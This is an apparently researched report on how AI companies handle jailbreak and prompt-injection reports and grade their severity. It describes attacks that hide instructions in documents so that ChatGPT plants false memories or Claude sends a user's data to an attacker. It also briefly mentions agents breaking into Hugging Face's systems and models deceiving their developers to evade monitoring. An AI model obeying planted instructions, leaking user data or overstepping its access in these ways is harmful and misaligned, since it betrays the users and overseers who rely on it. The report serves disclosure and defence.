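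A researcher first has to know which requests Fable 5 should refuse, because many hacking tasks are also routine security work. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block all requests for ransomware, other malware and the sabotage of power or water systems. It also wants them to block some everyday security work, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, until it has better ways to check who is asking. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix the rest.

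The classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic considers low-risk, because it would rather refuse some harmless work than let dangerous work through. A researcher may therefore bypass a block and get only something that any scanner could have provided. Anthropic could reasonably treat that report as minor, even though the safeguard failed. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, solving captchas or stealing from cryptocurrency wallets, though Anthropic blocks some of these requests with other classifiers. Anthropic doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, since it publishes those prompts.

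Ordinary software flaws in Anthropic's products go to a separate programme. In May 2026 Anthropic closed its older channel for these flaws to new reports and sent researchers to its public bug bounty, which pays only for reports with enough detail to reproduce the flaw (Anthropic, 2026). Someone who gets Claude to reveal another customer's data, write ransomware and explain how to grow a pathogen may therefore have to use three programmes, with a separate application for the one that covers pathogens.

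### Mindgard's report to Moonshot

A company may also fail to reply to a report. In July 2026 Mindgard, a British firm that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Mindgard says it began reporting the problem on 27 July and received no reply. It published its findings in September, and Moonshot got in touch after the BBC asked about them. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Moonshot told the BBC it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard.

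According to Mindgard, the jailbroken models discussed biological weapons and assassinations, and suggested other harmful topics unprompted. Kimi K2.6 might also have been able to run code and connect to the internet, which could have made it a base for cyberattacks. Mindgard didn't establish whether the advice on weapons or killings would have worked, so the finding shows that the safeguards failed but not how dangerous the failure was.

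According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, Moonshot said that Kimi had generally refused a high proportion of such requests in the company's own tests. Moonshot also said it welcomed outside testing. A high refusal rate doesn't refute Mindgard's finding unless Moonshot's testers also used jailbreaks, because a model may refuse nearly all direct requests for help with a weapon and still comply when someone uses a good jailbreak.

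Mindgard waited 36 to 65 days, depending on when in September it published. In software security, Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing, while the CERT Coordination Center, which handles vulnerability reports in the United States, normally allows 45. Mindgard left out the key technical details, which reduced the risk of going public before a fix. As a security company, it also gains customers from publicity, but that is no reason for Moonshot to leave a report unanswered. The claim that Moonshot didn't respond comes only from Mindgard. The rest of the timeline suggests that a journalist's question had more effect than the original report.

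Kimi is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Moonshot can add a filter to its own service within days, but not to copies that other people already have. For such a model, early warning matters more to the businesses that run their own copies, and a private message to the developer doesn't reach them.

### The case for a safe harbour

Researchers who test a model without permission may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise good-faith researchers two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension.

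The technical promise matters because researchers and criminals both send forbidden requests, and a company's monitoring software can't easily tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, so that the company wouldn't choose its own critics. They also wanted a fair appeal for anyone whose account the company had suspended. Under the legal proposal, criminals couldn't gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection depends on what a person does, including how they handle the results. It doesn't cover someone who uses a jailbreak to hurt people.

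Longpre and colleagues drew their evidence from the rules of seven AI companies and from their own experience. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, lost his Midjourney account after showing that the company's image generator could closely reproduce scenes from films. The paper also describes researchers who feared suspension or legal action. It makes a good case that the risk exists but does not count how many studies these fears prevented.

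Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities after seeing a draft of their proposal. By July 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules promised protection for research on model behaviour that followed its policy, though it usually paid nothing for the results. That protection is useful to academics, who may care more about keeping their accounts than about a reward. But the promise binds only OpenAI, not the owner of a website that an agent damages during a test.

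Anthropic's position is less clear. HackerOne lets companies declare a general safe harbour for security research and a separate one for AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic's older disclosure programme had the general one switched on and the AI setting blank. A blank setting isn't a refusal, and Anthropic was closing that programme anyway, but a researcher planning to jailbreak Claude outside a bounty would want an explicit promise. Researchers in Anthropic's biology bounty have clearer permission to test but can't publish freely. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to describe a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it.

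American law gives little help to researchers who want to test AI systems without the company's permission. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, including the power to suspend accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

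### One flaw, several companies

A flaw found in one model may also exist in others. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed attacks on models they could run themselves, and some of these also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude, though at very different rates. A researcher who reports such a flaw to only one developer leaves the other developers' customers exposed.

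*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes changes to how flaws in AI systems are reported. Researchers would fill in a standard report with the system's version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it breaks and how often it occurs. Companies would accept a much wider range of flaws than most bounties do, and would offer a safe harbour to those who report them. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer it concerned, and to businesses that had built products on the affected models. Software security has had such centres, including CERT, for decades.

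The paper is a proposal by specialists in software security, AI, law and policy, who had not tried the system on a large scale. Its main evidence is the gap between AI and software security, and the fact that some jailbreaks transfer between models. This evidence supports the need for coordination, but it doesn't show that a centre could handle the volume of AI reports, many of them trivial, or keep dangerous prompts secret while sending them to dozens of companies. A centre could reasonably test this by sharing only the most serious reports at first.

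In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other, but an outside researcher can't file a report through that agreement. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks, according to Quartz. A shared rating would help two companies discuss a report that both already had.

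The bounties' confidentiality terms make it harder for researchers to share findings with other companies. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 contest covered all prompts and findings, so a contestant whose jailbreak also worked on Claude would apparently have needed OpenAI's permission to warn Anthropic. A researcher in Anthropic's biology bounty who wanted to warn OpenAI would face the same problem.

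## What happens to a report after it arrives?

The company has to confirm that it has received a report, check whether the programme covers it and send it to the right team before anyone tries to reproduce or repair the failure. After the repair, the company and the researcher agree on what the researcher may publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have published most of these steps for security flaws, but they have published much less about how they handle jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour.

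### The steps for a security flaw

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to acknowledge a report of a security flaw within three business days. OpenAI (2025) sets this target in its policy on CVEs, the numbers that identify software flaws in a public list, and Anthropic sets it in its bug bounty rules. The acknowledgement confirms only that the report has arrived. Neither company sets a deadline for deciding whether the flaw is real or for fixing it. OpenAI promises updates when it has something noteworthy to share, and Anthropic promises its "best efforts" to keep the researcher informed.

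Many reports are out of scope. Anthropic's security bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, harmful answers or hallucinations, and the company asks researchers to email these to a separate address. It may also close theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or written by AI, unless the researcher has confirmed the flaw and can demonstrate it. This policy is reasonable because anyone can now generate a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist.

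A valid report still has to reach the right team. OpenAI's safety and security staff can pass reports to each other. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers the public one form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats and another for security flaws, so the researcher first decides where a report goes. That decision is hard when a prompt injection steals a user's files, because the attacker manipulates the model but takes the files through an ordinary network connection that a security engineer could close.

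The team then tries to reproduce the failure and may ask the researcher for more information. Even an accurate report can fail at this step. One of the attacks described below worked on the researcher's first attempt, but the model then kept refusing it until he changed the wording.

Companies also check for duplicates. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. In May 2026 it was working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding assistant. It warned researchers that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the planned fix would cover them. This saves Anthropic from handling the same problem repeatedly, but a researcher whose report is closed as a duplicate can't see the earlier report or tell how close the fix is.

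A company's own staff may already have found a flaw that an outsider reports. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in the rules that limit which web pages Claude can open (Willison, 2026). A malicious site could use it to learn a user's name, home city and employer. According to Willison, Anthropic closed the gap but paid no bounty, saying its own staff had already identified the problem.

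In software security, the team that maintains the affected product then usually takes charge of the repair, and the severity rating determines how urgently they work. OpenAI often reserves a CVE number once it has confirmed the flaw and begun working on a solution. The public policies contain little about how either company retests a repair, so researchers often retest it themselves and report again if they can still exploit the flaw.

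Companies want researchers to stay silent until a fix is ready. OpenAI's bounty rules of July 2024 set a target of authorising publication within 90 days of receiving a report. OpenAI's CVE policy sets no deadline but offers to agree on a date once a fix or sufficient protection is in place. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation, but lets them report similar flaws to other companies. It gives others less time when it finds flaws in their software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of sharing details with defenders after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch.

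Sometimes a company fixes a flaw without announcing it. SecurityWeek reports that two researchers separately found ways past the network restrictions in Claude Code. One of the flaws received a CVE number, and Anthropic fixed it in an update on 26 November 2025. Aonan Guan, who found the other, says Anthropic patched it silently. Customers who don't hear about a flaw have no reason to check whether anyone exploited it before the update.

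### Security flaw or "model safety issue"?

How staff label a report determines which of these steps apply to it. A security flaw usually gets an owner and a severity rating, and may get a CVE number. Customers can use that number to look up which versions of a program have the flaw, and security software can use it to search a company's computers for those versions. Anyone can also see later that the flaw existed and when the developer fixed it.

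OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content. A practical reason for this is that a CVE entry describes a specific flaw in specific versions of a program, and a jailbreak is often hard to describe that precisely.

Many real security flaws don't get a CVE number either. OpenAI generally issues CVE numbers only for software it distributes, such as a desktop app, not for flaws on its own servers. Users have to install an update to fix the app, whereas OpenAI can repair its servers without users doing anything. The lack of a CVE number is therefore weak evidence that a flaw in ChatGPT was minor.

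A report of a "model safety issue" may get no identifying number, named owner or deadline. The biology and cyber bounties give some jailbreaks a proper process, but a report that is neither a universal jailbreak nor a recognised security flaw can easily end up with nobody responsible for it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had this problem with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

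### Rehberger's report on ChatGPT's memory, 2024

In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory so that it could recall facts about a user across conversations. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how Rehberger hid instructions in documents and images that made ChatGPT save false memories when a user asked about those files. In one demonstration, according to Movieguide's *ChatGPT Security Breach*, ChatGPT recorded that its user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. The false memories stayed until the user deleted them. Rehberger could also make ChatGPT delete all its real memories.

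In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that an outsider could alter data in a ChatGPT user's profile and influence all their future conversations. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability, and Rehberger said he would like to understand why. He has the better argument, because most engineers would readily call it a security flaw if a stranger could add false entries to someone's online address book. But OpenAI could fairly have thought the harm was limited, since ChatGPT displayed a notice when it saved a memory and the user could delete it.

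In June, Rehberger sent a second report that showed a worse consequence. He planted a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app send an attacker everything the user typed and every reply, including in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* gives the timeline. OpenAI released a fixed version of the app in September, about four months after the first report. The company probably changed its mind because the second report demonstrated continuous data theft, though it hasn't publicly explained the decision.

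Rehberger had first reported part of this attack, the route by which the data left ChatGPT, to OpenAI in April 2023. OpenAI partly blocked that route in December, but only in the web version, and then released Mac and Android apps with the same weakness. It repaired the Mac app 17 months after the original report.

The September update stopped the app from leaking data by this route, but websites and documents could still plant memories. OpenAI had labelled that problem "model safety" and closed the report about it in May. The security company Tenable later found another way to plant memories that could leak personal information, and its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* listed it as unpatched.

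### Rehberger's report on data leaving Claude, 2025

By October 2025, Claude could run code and connect to a short list of approved internet addresses. Rehberger's *Claude Pirate*, a post on Embrace The Red, describes how hidden instructions in a document could get Claude to send a user's private data, including past conversations, to an attacker through one of these addresses. The post leaves out the exact prompt.

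Rehberger filed the report on 25 October. Anthropic closed it an hour later as out of scope, saying it was a model safety issue. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and responses, but it covered technical flaws such as misconfigurations. Rehberger argued that the default network settings were at fault, since they let a manipulated model send data to someone else's account. He considered this a security issue because it involved protection from adversaries rather than accidents.

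That slogan doesn't quite separate the two, because a criminal with a jailbreak is also an adversary. Asking who gets hurt is more useful. Here the user only asked Claude to read a document, and their own data was stolen. Protecting customers from theft is normally a security team's job, however the theft happens.

On 30 October Rehberger updated his post to say Anthropic had confirmed that flaws of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed his report. The company blamed a "process hiccup". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic told him this after he had published his findings. Unlike in the ChatGPT case, he doesn't mention sending any new technical evidence before Anthropic changed its position. Publicity may have prompted the reversal, or someone at Anthropic may have noticed the mistake independently.

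Anthropic accepted Rehberger's report, but the flaw remained. Its documentation already warned that an attacker could trick Claude into sending out data, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work that Anthropic had released two days earlier, had the same weakness. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding without fixing it.

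Anthropic eventually explained the repair in *How we contain Claude across products*, which credits an unnamed third party with reporting the problem. Cowork had checked only whether data was going to an approved address. It now also checks that the request belongs to the user's own session, so the data can't go to an attacker's account. Willison (2026) linked to the explanation on 30 May, so the repair came no more than seven months after Rehberger's report. But Anthropic describes the repair for Cowork, and Rehberger had tested the ordinary Claude chat.

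Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 no longer list adversarial testing of models as an exclusion. They still exclude problems with a model's "content and responses", and they don't mention data theft by prompt injection. Whoever sorts the next report of such theft will have to make the same judgement as in October 2025, but will now have a precedent.

### What kinds of repair are there?

A company can retrain the model to resist an attack. Engineers collect examples, train the model on them and test it again. This takes time and computing power, and it makes a bad response less likely without ruling it out. Anthropic reports that on one test of prompt injections, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt, the figure rose to between 5% and 6%.

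Adding or updating a filter is quicker, but it slightly raises the company's computing costs for each request and can block customers' legitimate work. A filter also works only if there is something for it to detect. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's own staff by emailing a colleague a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude to send out secret login details. The colleague ran the prompt in Claude Code, and Claude sent the details in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The defences were built around the user's intentions, and nothing looked unusual because the user had entered the instructions.

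Anthropic concluded that only limits on what Claude could reach would have prevented this. Such limits are changes to the product, and they can work even when the model has been completely fooled. After Paul's finding, for instance, Anthropic stopped Claude's web tool from following links inside the pages it had opened. This blocks any attack that depends on following those links, however the attack is worded, but it also makes Claude less useful for ordinary browsing.

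Adding a prompt that asks the user for permission is a weaker kind of product change. Anthropic found that people approved about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and that they paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Fixing a flaw by adding another prompt may therefore provide little extra protection.

The company can also ban or restrict an account. This takes little effort and can stop an attacker the same day, but it does not change the model. The attacker may return under another name or sell the method to someone else, and honest users can still run into the same failure by accident.

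Finally, the company can leave the product unchanged, perhaps because it thinks the harm is trivial or the user accepted the risk. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other programs on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the person who turned the mode on, not a vulnerability. If a report leads only to a clearer warning in the documentation, Anthropic may pay the researcher $100. Adding a warning takes almost no engineering work, but users have to find it and follow it.

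A repair can stop the reported example but miss its variants because engineers work from that example. They can train the model on it, write a filter that recognises it, and test until it no longer works. Another researcher may then get the same result with different words. In July 2024, one of Rehberger's prompts for planting memories in ChatGPT stopped working, and he found another that worked.

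Fixing the cause is more reliable, if engineers can find it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on files in a project folder before the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder. The attacks differed, but Anthropic fixed all three the same way, by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. Even then, an attacker can look for a different route. Rehberger warned that other addresses on Claude's approved list might allow similar leaks.

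### Which incidents must companies report to the authorities?

So far the company has decided for itself whom to tell. But new laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the largest models to notify the authorities of the most serious incidents. The table gives the main triggers and deadlines.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
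| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | Deaths | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

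Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also give members of the public a way to report them. A researcher who finds one therefore doesn't have to rely on the company to pass it on. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its reporting rules and whistleblower protection use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

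The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries such risk. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that has signed the code must report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. It sends a first report by the deadline and a fuller one later.

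Most red-team findings fall below these thresholds because the laws mainly cover harm that has happened, and the tester has shown only that it could happen. Rehberger demonstrated his attacks without stealing from anyone, and a contestant who gets a model to answer forbidden questions about biology hasn't injured anyone, even if the answers are accurate. Companies may have to describe such risks in their safety documents, but that is a separate duty from notifying an authority within days.

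California's rule on deception is the main exception, since it can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, so it doesn't cover much of what alignment testers find. Without that exclusion, the law would penalise developers for running such tests.

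A test can still cause a reportable incident if it affects people or systems outside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which could plausibly count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code. The break-in would be harder to fit into California's definition unless someone was injured or the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

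Older laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may also apply. If a criminal used a prompt injection to steal personal data from customers in the EU, the company responsible for the data would normally have 72 hours to notify a data protection authority. That duty depends on the risk to those customers, regardless of whether the company's staff filed the original report under security or model safety.

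## How do companies grade the severity of a finding?

For ordinary software, companies usually start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system. A flaw scores near the top if anyone on the internet can use it to take over a server without a password. It scores lower if the attacker needs an account or has to persuade a victim to click on something.

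FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* sorts its measurements into four groups. The Base group covers how an attacker can exploit a flaw and what damage follows, which FIRST treats as constant over time and the same for every user. Customers can adjust the result with the Threat group, for instance when criminals start using the flaw, and with the Environmental group, which reflects how the customers use the software. The Supplemental group adds background information.

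CVSS works well for a flaw like Log4Shell, which is in a logging component that many Java programs use. Attackers could use it to run almost any code on an affected machine. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives the flaw's score as 10 and estimates that about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. An unpatched server is as easy to take over today as it was in 2021, so the score still makes sense.

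CVSS is poorly suited to scoring jailbreaks. Its Base group measures damage to computer systems, such as stolen data or a crashed server. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot and gets it to write ransomware, the chatbot keeps running and nobody's data leaks. Any damage comes later, on someone else's computer, and only if the ransomware works. A jailbreak also becomes less valuable to attackers as their other tools improve, which a constant score can't reflect. CVSS also has no measure for the share of attempts that succeed, though a jailbreak may work only six times in twenty.

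### Microsoft's ratings for AI vulnerabilities

Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings to AI so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss reports in the same terms. The ratings cover attacks that manipulate a model's answers, tamper with its training, or use its answers to work out confidential information.

Microsoft gives its highest rating, Critical, to a prompt injection that steals another user's data, or acts with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. For example, hidden text in an email might make an assistant forward the victim's files as soon as the email arrives. If the victim has to click on something first, the rating drops to Important. Rehberger's 2025 attack on Claude required the user to ask about a document, so Microsoft would probably have rated a similar flaw in its own product Important.

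Severity depends as much on what the attacker can reach as on the method. Poisoning a model's training data is Critical if the model's decisions affect other people, but Low if they affect only the attacker. Copying a highly confidential model through its answers is Critical, while copying a public one is Low.

Microsoft doesn't treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, even if the prompt is confidential. It also gives no severity level to an attack that only changes what the model writes, which it calls a "content-related issue" and assesses separately under its Responsible AI principles. A jailbreak that produces ransomware for the person who asked and one that produces a rude poem would probably both fall into this group. The ratings work well for judging how badly an attacker could hurt a customer through a Microsoft product, but not for comparing how dangerous different answers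 are.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for comparing jailbreaks, when it brought Claude Fable 5 back after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak. It had drafted the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they can find and fix flaws in software. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and hopes it will let AI developers and governments describe the risk of a jailbreak in the same terms.

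The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it, so the step from 3 to 4 is much larger than the step from 1 to 2. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

| Axis | What the scorer judges | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
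| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

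Anthropic measures uplift on an axis called capability gain, with a maximum score of 4. The baseline includes scanners, public hacking tools and comparable AI systems. Wrong answers lower the score. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out, and that expert might have found them without the model.

Anthropic distinguishes skill at hacking from skill at using language models. A jailbreak that helps even the best hackers but takes a prompting specialist days to operate would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. The scores would be reversed for a jailbreak that anyone could use by pasting in one sentence but that produced only what a beginner could find in a textbook.

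If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Anthropic can raise this level if it seems to understate the real danger, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity level. A single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, may be dangerous enough to need a response even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow and unreliable. The company may have no quick way to block the technique. Or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with another unfixed problem.

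Anthropic also published worked examples, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

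Anthropic's Log4Shell examples show that the same model behaviour can receive very different severity ratings. If a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, the capability gain is large, because the attacker learns a way to break into a vast number of computers before anyone else knows about it.

The other axes could still lower the total. If the jailbreak finds only Log4Shell, it scores zero for breadth. If a researcher has reported the jailbreak privately after months of work, it also scores zero for discoverability. But in 2021 Log4Shell would have been a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, which is the kind of output Anthropic gives as a reason to raise the level.

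Today, every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak has zero capability gain. Scoring stops there, and the finding drops to CJS-0. The flaw's CVSS score is still 10 because CVSS measures what an attacker can do to an unpatched server, while CJS measures how much the jailbreak helps the attacker do it.

A CJS level therefore needs the date of scoring and preferably a list of the tools the scorer compared. Otherwise, two people could disagree about a jailbreak's severity only because one scored it six months after the other.

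### What if every model improves?

Log4Shell became less dangerous partly because defenders had patched their servers and could scan for the flaw. A baseline can also rise because attackers have better tools, in which case a falling score doesn't mean anyone is safer.

This happened within months of the scale's publication. Fable 5 is a safeguarded version of Anthropic's Mythos class of models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By September 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic tested how well GLM-5.3 and Mythos could write complete attacks on the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test,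 GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, so it had reason to stress the dangers of Zhipu's model, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already reached a similar conclusion. If both are right, a jailbreak that gives access to Fable 5's skill at writing attacks on Chrome helps attackers much less than it did in July. But the danger to Chrome users has grown, because more people can now write these attacks.

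Small gains can also add up. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and a jailbreak of each new model lets an attacker finish an attack in 20% less time than with the best earlier one. Each jailbreak looks modest against its own baseline, but after all five, the attack takes about a third of the original time (0.8^5 is about 0.33). No single CJS score would show the total reduction.

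It is also unclear whether the baseline should include jailbroken models from other companies. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tried combinations of publicly documented techniques on four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,000. Including jailbroken models in the baseline would mean that the weakest safeguards at any one company lower the severity of every other company's jailbreaks, but excluding them would leave out a tool that a criminal can get for less than $100.

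Anthropic has a good reason to use a moving baseline. Defenders also use Fable 5, and blocking work that any other model will do slows them down without stopping an attacker. A company deciding how soon to fix a jailbreak needs to know what it adds to what attackers can already do. But a government that wants to know whether AI is making cyberattacks easier needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question for the whole industry.

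### Adding the four scores

Each level stands for a multiple of the one below, so adding points is like multiplying the quantities behind them. If each point meant three times the danger, a jailbreak with two extra points for breadth and one for ease of weaponization would be 27 times as dangerous (9 × 3). Multiplying is a reasonable way to combine how much harm an attack does with how likely it is to happen. Zero capability gain needs its own rule because adding zero leaves the other points in place, whereas multiplying by zero would give zero.

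The weak point is that this method treats a point as worth the same on every axis. One jailbreak might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, while another scores 1, 2, 1 and 1, for the same total of 5. The first gives an expert-level attack on one target to a single reporter who has kept it confidential, so the company may have time to fix it quietly. The second gives many people a little help and may already be spreading. A company should handle these differently, so it would do better to publish all four scores alongside the level. CVSS scores already come with a string of letters that records each choice behind the number.

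The discoverability score also depends on who else knows the technique, which nobody can observe. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero, but a criminal who had also found it wouldn't report it. Keeping a bounty finding confidential also lowers its score, even if the same technique is circulating in a private chat group.

Other scales weigh their factors differently. 0DIN, a bug bounty for generative AI that Mozilla started, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of the score on how many companies and models the technique affects, 30% on its flexibility across subjects and 30% on the danger of the output. A technique that works on every company's model would therefore score higher with 0DIN, but it might score lower on Anthropic's scale if attackers could already get the same help from a competitor's model. Either approach can be right,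 depending on whether the score is meant to guide an industry-wide repair or one company's response.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though the outlet couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

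The Forum uses almost the same four axes but scores each from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. The capability gain score sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. This apparently stops a useless jailbreak from getting a high rating just because it is well known, and it avoids some of the problems of simply adding the scores.

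The Forum also gives concrete criteria for some scores. To get 3 for scope, a jailbreak must work without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding software flaws and writing malware. It gets 3 for ease of deployment if a novice can use it with little effort to run an automated attack. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards.

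That last definition could make jailbreaks of weaker models hard to score. A jailbreak might remove every safeguard from a small model but give attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It would then fit the descriptions of both 3 and 0. The scorer would presumably choose 0, since the Forum is interested in gains over existing tools.

The Forum still expects companies to deal with a finding that scores zero, through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. One of its examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy this service or use a model with fewer safeguards, so the gain is zero unless the jailbroken model does it better.

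The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. According to El lado del mal, Anthropic already uses its scale to measure the techniques that researchers report through its cyber jailbreak bounty.

### Who decides the score?

In that bounty, Anthropic scores jailbreaks of its own model, and it benefits from low scores because higher ones would bring urgent repairs or pressure to withdraw a product. The ban on lowering a level partly protects against this conflict of interest, but it applies only after someone has chosen the four scores. The capability gain score has the most influence, because a zero there ends the process.

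Choosing that score requires more than looking at the researcher's demonstration. A careful researcher may demonstrate a jailbreak on something harmless, such as a flaw from a tutorial, to avoid creating a real weapon. That demonstration would score zero by itself, so someone has to try the same technique on harder tasks before concluding that it gives attackers nothing. If the company skips this step, the finding will stay at zero, which is the result the company would prefer.

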